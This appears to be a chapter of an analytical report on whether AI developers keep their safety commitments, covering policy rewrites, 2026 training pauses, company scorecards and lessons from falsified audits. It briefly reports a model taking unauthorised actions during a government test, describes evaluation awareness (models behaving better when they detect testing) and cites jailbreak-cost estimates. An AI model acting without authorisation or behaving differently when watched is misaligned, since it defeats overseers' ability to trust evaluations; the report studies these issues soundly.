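Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
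- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safety measures are as good as theirs.

"Highly capable" means, for now, that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is what people who worry about a race usually have in mind. The second promise is also fragile, as Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic shows. If four competitors are each independently 80% likely to have strong safety measures, the chance that all four do is only 41%.

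Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could end up less safe. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The argument is serious, but Anthropic could have raised it in 2023, when it made the original promise. In July 2024 the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, since investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

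Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason for dropping the pause. He wrote, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". The company's own employees judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, and if they found that it had, the company could have been forced into a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

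If Karnofsky is right, a strict promise can make a company's test results less trustworthy, because the people who interpret them know the penalty for a bad result. Removing the penalty should make the company more willing to admit that a model is dangerous. Observers can check whether Anthropic reports crossing thresholds more often, and on weaker evidence, than it did before February 2026. They should also be more sceptical of any company that promises to stop at a threshold and keeps reporting that its models fall just below it.

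Version 3.0 also added recurring duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, about once a year, commission an outside review of whether it followed its procedures. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Observers can check whether a report came out on time, whereas the old pause commitment might have gone untested for years, but regular reporting is not a substitute for a commitment to stop.

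Many outsiders consider the change a broken commitment. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that some now think AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. Anthropic has carried out much of its policy, so that conclusion goes too far. A promise that a company can amend is better read as a forecast of what the company will do as long as keeping the promise doesn't require too much sacrifice.

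### How to read a rewrite

The best way to assess a revised safety commitment is to check whether the old version would have allowed the company to release its next model. If the old version would have blocked the release, the company has avoided a breach by changing the rule. Otherwise, the revision may be routine.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2 of its policy, which narrowed a security standard called ASL-3 to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual access and skill. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, not from the few employees capable of stealing the model. This may be correct, but anyone who read the new version that week would have known that the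 company was lowering a requirement just before it had to meet it.

Anthropic makes comparing versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* easier than it has to. It keeps old versions online and provides marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It lists none for version 3.0, a rewrite so complete that a mark-up would probably have been unreadable. The changelog in version 3.4 (2026) shows five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, compared with four in the previous two and a half years. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

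### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their pledges to pause in different ways. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described the changes as moving the goalposts. That description is fair, although Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI.

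Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI can lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability and no comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's promises to delay can lapse more easily, because they apply only when there is strong evidence about its competitors, which may never exist. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month judges a model partly by whether it would uniquely enable an attack, a test the model may no longer meet if a competitor already offers the same ability.

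OpenAI's condition is the easiest to monitor because the company has to announce any use of it. An observer who wants to predict whether any of the four companies will keep its promise also has to follow that company's competitors, because a release by the least careful of them could weaken several frameworks even if their wording stays the same.

### Training pauses in August 2026

Companies have also accepted delays for the sake of safety. The best-documented case began with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI immediately stopped its leading models from running research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms the pause and refers to "great cost and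 delays to frontier research". The next steps concerned a new model called Astra:

- On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, and paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls.
- On 18 August it confirmed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.
- On 28 August it restarted that run, which was for future versions of Astra.
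- On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical, the first model to reach that level, as it explained in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).
- On 3 September it released Astra and published OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same day.

Whether this satisfied the framework depends on how one reads "halt further development". OpenAI halted only the work that fell short of its new controls, and some training of Astra continued. But the framework requires a halt only until the company has *specified* adequate safeguards, and OpenAI announced stricter controls on the day it disclosed the problem. On that reading OpenAI complied, and the rule is much less demanding than it sounds. OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite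 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic paused too. As Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the British institute. The company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Anthropic paused even though it had already dropped its original commitment to do so.

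Both pauses are good evidence that the companies can stop when they want to. They are weaker evidence that the frameworks made them stop, because each followed an alarming incident that regulators, customers and investors were watching. To use invented figures, suppose that 95% of companies that take their frameworks seriously would pause after such an incident, and 60% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.6, so a pause would raise an observer's estimate that a company is serious from 50% to 61%. Suppose also that 60% of serious companies, but only 10% of the others, would hold back a model because of a test result that nobody outside has heard of. That ratio is 6, which would raise the estimate from 50% to 86%. A quiet delay is stronger evidence than a public one, if outsiders ever find out about it.

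Nolan notes that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public and seemed to be competing over which was more attentive to safety. A pause can therefore bring a company some benefit. Because the two leading developers paused at about the same time, neither found out how much a company loses by pausing alone, the situation that worried Anthropic in February.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said the company was working on a framework for this. If OpenAI adopts such a rule and then delays a run because the documentation is inadequate, without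 pressure from a public incident, that would be stronger evidence that it is carrying out its commitments than anything it did in August.

### Restricted releases and a lost contract

A company can also limit who can use a model. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Limiting access means giving up possible sales, but it can also suit a company that is short of computing power or wants to charge large clients more. The restriction is more convincing as a safety measure if the company names the ability that prompted it and says what would have to change before it widened access.

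Delays are harder to interpret than restrictions because outsiders rarely know the original release date. A company that is late for engineering reasons can say that it was being careful. OpenAI's account of Astra is more useful than most because it gives dates for the work OpenAI stopped and for the restart of its largest run. It gives no figure for how much money the company lost.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and, according to the Future of Life Institute, lost the contract over its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The refusal was a costly signal, since a company with no real objection would have signed, but it is evidence only about those two limits. The institute also reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was later asked about a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he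 said he did not know how the system had been used, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A firm refusal on one issue is a poor guide to how broadly a company draws its other limits, or to whether it will delay a model that fails a test.

The cases the public hears about are a biased sample. Companies announce the promises they keep, while groups such as the Midas Project look for the ones they break. Neither has much reason to report an ordinary release in which the company ran its tests, found a minor problem and fixed it a week late. Any count based on published cases will therefore overrepresent dramatic successes and failures.

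### How early each signal appears

| Signal | Example | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional wording in a framework | OpenAI expects to update its rules before any model is Critical | 16 months before it found that Astra might be |
| Rewritten requirement | Anthropic narrows its ASL-3 security standard | Eight days before it released the first model under that standard |
| Warning that a threshold is near | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | 27 days before release |
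| New reading of a rule in a system card | OpenAI's note on long-range autonomy | At the release of GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Missing test results | Google's updated Deep Think | From the day of release |

The first three signals appeared early enough for a customer, journalist or regulator to ask questions before the release. But missing results show a possible breach only once people are using the model. Observers should save a copy of each card on the day it is published, because companies edit them. For example, OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores 19 days after release and recorded the correction in a public log.

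Version histories give the most warning for the least effort, but only to readers who ask what the changes would mean for a model that is nearly ready. These readers can also ask a company in advance how it interprets a vague rule. If OpenAI had explained in January how it interpreted the cybersecurity row of its table, outsiders could have challenged that interpretation before a model depended on it.

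## Scorecards of AI companies: what they measure and what they miss

Few customers, journalists or legislators have time to compare framework versions and system cards from a dozen companies. Scorecards spare them much of this reading. The people who make scorecards turn commitments into items they can check, mark each company on every item, and publish a total. Totals make companies easy to compare, but two companies can get the same total for very different reasons, and most marks depend on what companies have written about themselves.

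### The White House commitments as 30 questions

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for weaknesses by having people attack them (red-teaming), report what the models can do, and protect the models' weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. After a year, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence "patchy".

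Jennifer Wang and three colleagues later made a much more detailed check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and marked every company on each, making 480 judgements in all. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

The average score was 53%, although the abstract gives 52% on the conference website and 54% in the published proceedings. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 marks (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with four marks (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it.

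One of the items comes from the commitment on weights, in which companies promised "a robust insider threat detection program". To earn the mark, a company had to have such a programme for its models or AI services. These are five of the sixteen decisions:

| Company | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | Its Responsible Scaling Policy refers to an insider risk programme |
| OpenAI | 0 | No evidence found |
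| Amazon | 0 | No evidence specific to its Nova models |
| Salesforce | 0 | It offers insider threat detection as a service, but does not clearly use it for its own AI systems |
| Palantir | 1 | It does not appear to develop frontier models, so it passes by default |

Anthropic was the only company to earn this mark with evidence. A passage in its own policy was enough, and nobody inspected the programme.

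Two of the researchers scored every item separately, giving a source and a quotation for each, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (76%). This agreement was only moderate, since they would have agreed about half the time if they had handed out passes at random at the final rate of 53%. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. For instance, it is difficult to decide what a company must do to "advance privacy".

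Some items did little to distinguish the companies. All sixteen described their models' capabilities and had joined a government consortium on AI safety, and none earned the mark for helping citizens understand AI. On four other items, only Apple scored differently from the rest. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership itself earned each Forum member two marks for sharing information, together worth seven percentage points.

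### When silence counts as failure

In this scorecard, a 0 means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company did nothing. This rule matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored 0, counting Palantir as a 0. The paper's tables give Palantir full marks by default, which raises the average to 23% and reduces the number of zeros to 10.

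Companies have good reason to say little about how they guard their model weights, since the details could help a thief. They had also not promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. Suppose half of all companies run a real insider threat programme and one in five of those mentions it in public. The average score on that item would be 10%, and a zero would lower an observer's estimate of the chance that a company has a programme only from 50% to 44%. A score of 1 would be much more informative, as long as companies do not invent programmes.

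Silence is stronger evidence of inaction in the case of bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. A company gains more from a bounty when more people know about it, so it has little reason to keep one secret. Eight companies scored zero on the two items about bounties and similar rewards, and most of those zeros probably reflect inaction.

Wang and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that it lets companies control their own scores. They also point out that each item on model weights had been met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without weakening their security. This is a persuasive argument for disclosing that a security programme exists, but not for disclosing its details. Wang and colleagues suggest that future commitments should require companies to report what they have done, perhaps after six months.

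The same rule can also be too generous. OpenAI earned the mark for advancing safety research because it had developed its Preparedness Framework, a policy document. Press reports about the Superalignment team's lack of computing power did not count as evidence. Meta earned the mark for protecting children because it had partnered with two child-protection groups, even though the researchers thought encryption on its platforms prevented the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, a weakness the G7 compliance scores share.

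Default passes also inflate some totals. The average for watermarking, which helps people identify AI-generated content, was 92%, partly because companies without audio or image models passed automatically. Palantir received seven of its 14 marks by default. Counting only the items that applied to each company would lower Palantir's score from 47% to 30% and Anthropic's from 80% to 77%.

### The AI Safety Index

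The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses expert grades instead of yes-or-no checklists. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June, including news reports and model test results, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best.

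| Company | Grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The numerical scores are more useful than the letter grades. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score is only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+, and the report gives its grade as C+ in one place. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are practically tied.

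Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain, so a serious failure could count for more than a minor omission, which a count of yes-or-no items does not allow. The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed or which indicator lowered a company's grade.

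The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps directly, because it is one of the 37 indicators and gives the reviewers more evidence. Disclosure can also hurt a company. OpenAI was the only one to disclose how its external testing related to internal use of a model, and it admitted that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The reviewers criticised this gap, but other companies may have the same gap without disclosing it.

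The institute acknowledges several limits to its method. It relies mainly on public information, so it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little. It can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It may undervalue practices that are hard to document, such as safety culture, and its measures of current harm probably miss much of the damage that AI products do. It also leaves out investment in protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it, whereas Wang and colleagues scored the same lack of disclosure as zero. Leaving it out is fairer to companies that protect their weights without disclosing how, but it also lets a company neglect that security without losing marks.

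One of the index's main findings is that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The institute bases this judgement on three companies, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, where it found that leaders' reassuring public messages did not match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It did not measure a correlation between commitments and practice. The whistleblowing grades provide more direct support, because the index assesses a company's written policy separately from its record. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies.

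The finding also casts doubt on some of the index's own indicators. Five of the 37 give companies credit for signing or taking part in something: the Seoul commitments, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a G7 reporting scheme, the institute's survey, and a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company's refusal to sign the superintelligence statement may reflect its politics more than how it tests its models.

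### What kind of evidence the index counts

The table sorts the 37 indicators by the kind of evidence each one requires. "Documents" covers policies, disclosures, signatures and public statements. "Resources" covers money, staff time and access to models. "Conduct" covers what a company does, and "results" covers how its models behave or what harm they have done. The sorting is a judgement based on the institute's short definitions.

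| Kind of evidence | Indicators | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 17 | 46% | The four indicators on safety frameworks; the quality of the whistleblowing policy |
| Resources | 2 | 5% | Bug bounties; support for outside researchers |
| Conduct | 13 | 35% | Testing for dangerous capabilities; monitoring models used inside the company |
| Results | 5 | 14% | Four sets of safety benchmarks; the record of serious incidents |

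Several indicators could be placed in a different category. For example, the indicator on reporting incidents to governments covers both promises and track records, but counts here as conduct. Moving a few indicators would still leave documents with a large share of the total, and resources and results together with only about a fifth.

The small share for resources is the most surprising, since a company needs money and staff to turn a promise into a working procedure. None of the 37 indicators specifically measures a company's own safety budget, its computing power for safety research or the size of its safety team. The survey includes questions about teams, and reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a little credit for having them, but if a company halved its safety staff, the indicators might not show it.

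Even the conduct indicators depend heavily on documents. Reviewers usually know that a company tested a model because its system card reports the test. But a false claim about a particular test is riskier for the company than a vague policy, because an employee or an outside tester can contradict it.

The index is broader than some other scorecards. Stelling and colleagues, for example, assessed only documents, making 65 judgements about each of twelve companies' frameworks. This is a sensible way to find out whether a framework is specific enough to hold a company to, but a company could score highly before applying its framework to any model.

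Sorting the indicators also helps readers who want to know whether a company keeps its promises. They can learn more from the evidence for the conduct and results indicators, which the institute publishes in an appendix, than from the overall grade. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their best grades for information sharing, where eight of the ten indicators are about documents. Their worst grades were for preparing to control far more capable AI, where no company got above a D+.

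### Simpler registers

Other projects record whether a company has done one particular thing. METR's list of published safety frameworks is the easiest to check because it links to the documents. All twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025 were already on it early that year, soon after the Seoul deadline. METR still updates the list, which now includes version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai (which had signed at Seoul as Zhipu.ai) still had no framework.

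A count of frameworks is hard to dispute but does not measure their quality, and METR warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing it. METR's separate comparison of the twelve frameworks gives a better idea of what they contain. METR found that all twelve describe some form of accountability and how the company will update the framework. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and only seven include a commitment to tests that bring out a model's full abilities. Without that commitment, a company could keep a model's test results below the thresholds by testing half-heartedly.

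The Midas Project (2025) went beyond counting with its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which assessed whether each company had done what it promised. Nine days after the deadline, it announced that a majority of the original sixteen signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had "failed to live up to every component of the promise". This presumably means that each missed at least one component, not all of them, because Meta had published a framework by then. Others have used the tracker as a reference, including the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), which mentions it in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). But the announcement only covers the situation in February 2025, when xAI, for example, had published just a draft.

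AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, has lapsed. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated it on 15 September 2025, and last updated a companion site on companies' safety claims two weeks earlier. The institute still uses his record of safety research and adds newer papers itself. He wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which launched the current version, that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. Its links and quotations are still useful for research on 2025, but its scores predate Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause. By contrast, SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' frameworks, updated its ratings in July 2026.

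### Whether scores predict anything

The White House scores allow a small test of whether companies that score higher are more likely to publish a safety framework. Ten of the sixteen scored companies also signed the Seoul commitments, so they were due to publish one by February 2025. The eight whose frameworks METR lists had averaged 68% on the White House items, and the other two, IBM and Inflection AI, had averaged 45%. If scores were unrelated to publishing a framework, the two companies without one would rank this low or lower about 9% of the time.

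However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published frameworks when the scoring ended, so their scores could not have predicted publication. Without those three, the chance of such a low ranking rises to 19%. This is weak evidence that companies with good records on one set of promises are more likely to keep another, and that other promise was only to publish a document.

The scores are less useful for judging whether a company will keep promises that require a sacrifice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were all among the six highest scorers for 2024, and all four later weakened their pledges to pause, so a score of 80% did not mean that a company would keep its hardest promise. This does not show that high scorers are less reliable, since a company that never promised to pause has no pledge to weaken.

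OpenAI's later conduct shows how a yes-or-no item can be right and still mislead. In 2024 it earned all three marks for red-teaming. In 2026 it released GPT-5.5 after Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model's safeguards, but the institute could not verify that their final version worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity method of getting help with cyberattacks. The company was still using outside testers, as its 2024 marks would suggest, but those marks did not show whether an independent body would get to check the version that went on sale.

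The index's grades can be given a stricter check by comparing them with an independent test of safeguards published the same month. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit research group FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models.

| Company | Index grade | Model tested | Estimated cost to an attacker |
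|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Claude Fable 5 | Above $14,000 (none found) |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Above $14,000 (none found) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Grok 4.5 | $58 |

Ranking the companies by grade or by the cost of defeating their safeguards gives the same order, but the gaps in grade don't match the gaps in cost. Google DeepMind and xAI are 1.36 points apart, and the cost of defeating their safeguards differs by a factor of about five at most. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a C and are only 0.27 points apart, yet an attacker would need at least 47 times as much money to defeat OpenAI's safeguards. A customer who assumed from the grades that these two companies had similar protection against misuse would have been badly wrong.

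Four cases can show very little. Even if the grades were unrelated to the strength of safeguards, the order would match this well one time in twelve. A company's resources, rather than its attitude to safety, could also explain a match, because a company with more money and staff may find it easier both to write good documents and to build strong safeguards. FAR.AI adds that withstanding its attacks does not certify a model as secure. The test also covers only one of the many things the companies have promised to do.

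DeepSeek, which has an F in the index, is a possible fifth case. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro were brittle. This fits the pattern, but they did not test the model alongside the other four, so it cannot be ranked with them.

Safeguards can also change faster than a twice-yearly grade. In July 2026 the security company F5 Labs (2026) gave xAI's Grok 4.3 a security score of 16, the lowest among the latest flagship models, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 the highest, 93. F5 Labs' later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* lists the newer Grok 4.7 in third place, also with 93. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose to 98 in the same table, so the test may have changed a little, but probably not enough to explain the 77-point difference between the two Grok models. F5 sells security products and benefits from drawing attention to weak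 models. Still, if its scores are roughly right, xAI's F was a poor guide to the safeguards on a model it released soon afterwards.

Agreement between scorecards is no substitute for this kind of test. The White House scores and the index rank the four companies they share in the same order, except that OpenAI and Anthropic change places, but both draw on many of the same documents. FAR.AI could provide a better check by testing a model from each of the nine companies under identical conditions, some months after the institute publishes its grades. With only nine companies, the test results and the grades would need a rank correlation of about 0.7 to meet the usual standard for statistical significance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order.

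## False evidence of compliance and what outside inspection adds

Scorecards mostly rely on unverified self-reports, so a company that falsifies its reports can get the same marks as one that does the work. Outsiders can detect a delayed commitment from signs such as a missed deadline, an empty post or an unspent budget, but a company that falsifies compliance deliberately covers up those signs. It may even look better than an honest company, because real tests run late and turn up problems. A company that invents its test results will probably also publish a tidy system card and name a safety officer, so only evidence from someone it does not control is likely to expose it.

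In the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, Deep Think and Grok, critics accused the companies of skipping steps or reading their rules narrowly, not of making up results. The best evidence on falsification comes from other fields, where people later compared false records with independent ones.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, to test whether auditors would report more honestly if the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

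Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit based on measurements in three seasons. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants hired their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

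The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a check but not which plants the colleges would visit.
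- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings.

Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, and put 73% between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. Auditors seem to have picked a figure just under the limit because it passed without looking suspicious. They did this even for some very clean plants, perhaps because inventing a number was cheaper than documenting a low one. Duflo and colleagues also considered whether plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, or whether the regulator had set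 the limit where most plants already were. Either would have made the colleges' readings cluster just under the limit too.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that the colleges found in that band | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
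| Likelihood ratio of an auditor's report that a reading is within the limit | 1.5 | 7 |

The likelihood ratios are calculated from the study's averages, assuming that auditors never reported a reading within the limit as over it. For an observer who started out thinking a reading was 50% likely to be within the limit, an auditor's report that it was would have raised that probability to 61% under the old rules and 88% under the new ones.

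Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, but that comparison was not randomised.

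Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of the other plants. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of its actions against plants just above it.

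The study covered one state for two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors might eventually collude with the people checking them. Still, the study is unusually strong evidence that a clean audit can mean very little when the inspected company chooses and pays the auditor. The old system's certificates and rotation rules did not prevent widespread false reporting.

The cluster below the limit is also a warning sign that outsiders can look for without an inspector, if they have enough readings. xAI's model scored 49% against a limit of 50%, but that is only one result and could easily be genuine. If twenty models from one company all scored just inside its thresholds, that would be a good reason to ask for a repeat test.

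### Iraq's growth media

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to accept the destruction of its biological weapons under international supervision, as UNSCOM (1998), the UN's inspection body, recounted in a later report. Iraq at first denied ever having had an offensive biological programme. According to FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, UNSCOM responded in autumn 1994 by trying to draw up a "material balance" of the equipment and growth media that Iraq had acquired. Growth media are nutrients for growing bacteria, which hospitals use to diagnose infections and weapons makers can use to produce anthrax. The calculation is simple:

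unexplained amount = amount bought − amount put to known uses − amount still in store

Former suppliers gave the inspectors information about Iraq's large purchases of growth media. Iraq could choose what to declare and what to show visitors, but it could not alter its suppliers' records. The 1994 review strengthened the inspectors' suspicion that a factory called Al Hakam made biological agents. In May and June 1995, the inspectors asked Iraq to explain the evidence.

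In July, partly because of the purchasing evidence, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but it denied having put them in weapons. It abandoned that denial in August, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. According to *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*, UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, reported on 13 October that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents and prepared them for use.

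The same arithmetic later misled people. In December 2002 the US State Department cited at least 2,160 kilograms of growth media that Iraq had not verifiably accounted for, and American officials treated such gaps as a sign of hidden weapons. The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, explains that UNSCOM used "unaccounted for" when records were missing, incomplete or inconsistent, which does not prove that the material still exists. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched the country for weapons, found signs that Iraq hoped to restart its programme, but no direct evidence that it had used its home-made growth media to produce anthrax after 1991. An unexplained gap is a reason to investigate, but poor record-keeping can cause one as easily as secret production can.

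### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official American emissions test because their software detected it. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the full emissions controls on only during testing. In normal driving the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. According to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, which closely matched the pattern of the federal test.

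A nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test three European diesel models. Emissions on the road did not match those in the laboratory, and the findings prompted investigations by the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its Californian counterpart. In September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted what it had done, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The EPA issued its formal notice on 18 September. By then Volkswagen had been selling the cars for about seven years, and Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* puts the number in the United States at roughly 482,000.

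The university researchers needed only some cars and a way to measure exhaust on the road, not Volkswagen's software or permission. Anyone with access to a released AI model can similarly compare its behavior in a standard test with its behavior in ordinary use.

An AI company can also produce misleading evidence of compliance without being dishonest. Some models can detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better as a result. Accurate test results could therefore still mislead people about how a model behaves outside the test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough.

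### Which AI commitments leave records elsewhere

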